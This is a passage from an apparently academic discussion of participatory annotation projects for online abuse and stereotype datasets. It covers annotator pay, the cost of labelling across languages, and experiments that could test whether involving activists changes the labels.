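Pay is hard to compare. Uli paid by the number of posts, but the paper doesn't give the rate and reports that there is little guidance on what experts should earn. Payment per post also rewards speed, which is a drawback when a remark needs thought. Hada and colleagues report that Karya pays 20 times the minimum wage, but they give no rate for the task, and several of them work for Karya. The SPICE fee was worth about 12 dollars, so the valid responses cost around 8,000 dollars before the cost of staff and local coordinators. SHADES credited its contributors as authors, which is more useful to a researcher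 than it would be to a farm worker in Kannauj.

Labelling abuse is hard to repeat across languages. Uli's core team needed members who spoke each language, and the annotators went through two or three rounds of practice and discussion. The team doubts that it could have done this for ten languages. Collecting stereotypes takes less training, which is partly why SHADES and SAFARI could cover more languages. A list of stereotypes can be used to test a model, but training a filter still requires thousands of labelled posts.

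### Would a conventional dataset have done as well?

None of these projects shows how much participation changed the labels, because none had a conventional team label the same texts. Comparing Uli's annotator agreement or model scores with another dataset's wouldn't show this either, since the posts and questions differ.

A few studies come close to answering this question. Waseem compared activists' labels with amateurs', but he also used the activists' labels as the standard of correctness. A pilot study, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, had crowdworkers relabel data from a widely used sexism dataset and recorded their identities and attitudes. Unlike the American study of anti-Black posts, it found no correlation between annotators' attitudes and their labels. But it tested only whether it mattered who the annotators were, and they could not change the task.

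The Uli team could make a partial comparison with little extra work. It already has two judgements of every post it selected, one from models trained on older datasets and one from activists. If the activists often marked posts as abusive that the models had scored as harmless, reading those posts could show what the older datasets had missed. The posts might be mostly veiled insults, or mostly political arguments that the activists disliked.

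A full experiment would have to separate the effect of who annotates from the effect of the guidelines they use. Activists and ordinary annotators would label the same posts, half under Uli's guidelines and half under a standard definition of hate speech. If ordinary annotators using Uli's guidelines marked nearly the same posts as the activists, a project could consult activists about the guidelines and spare them from reading most of the posts.
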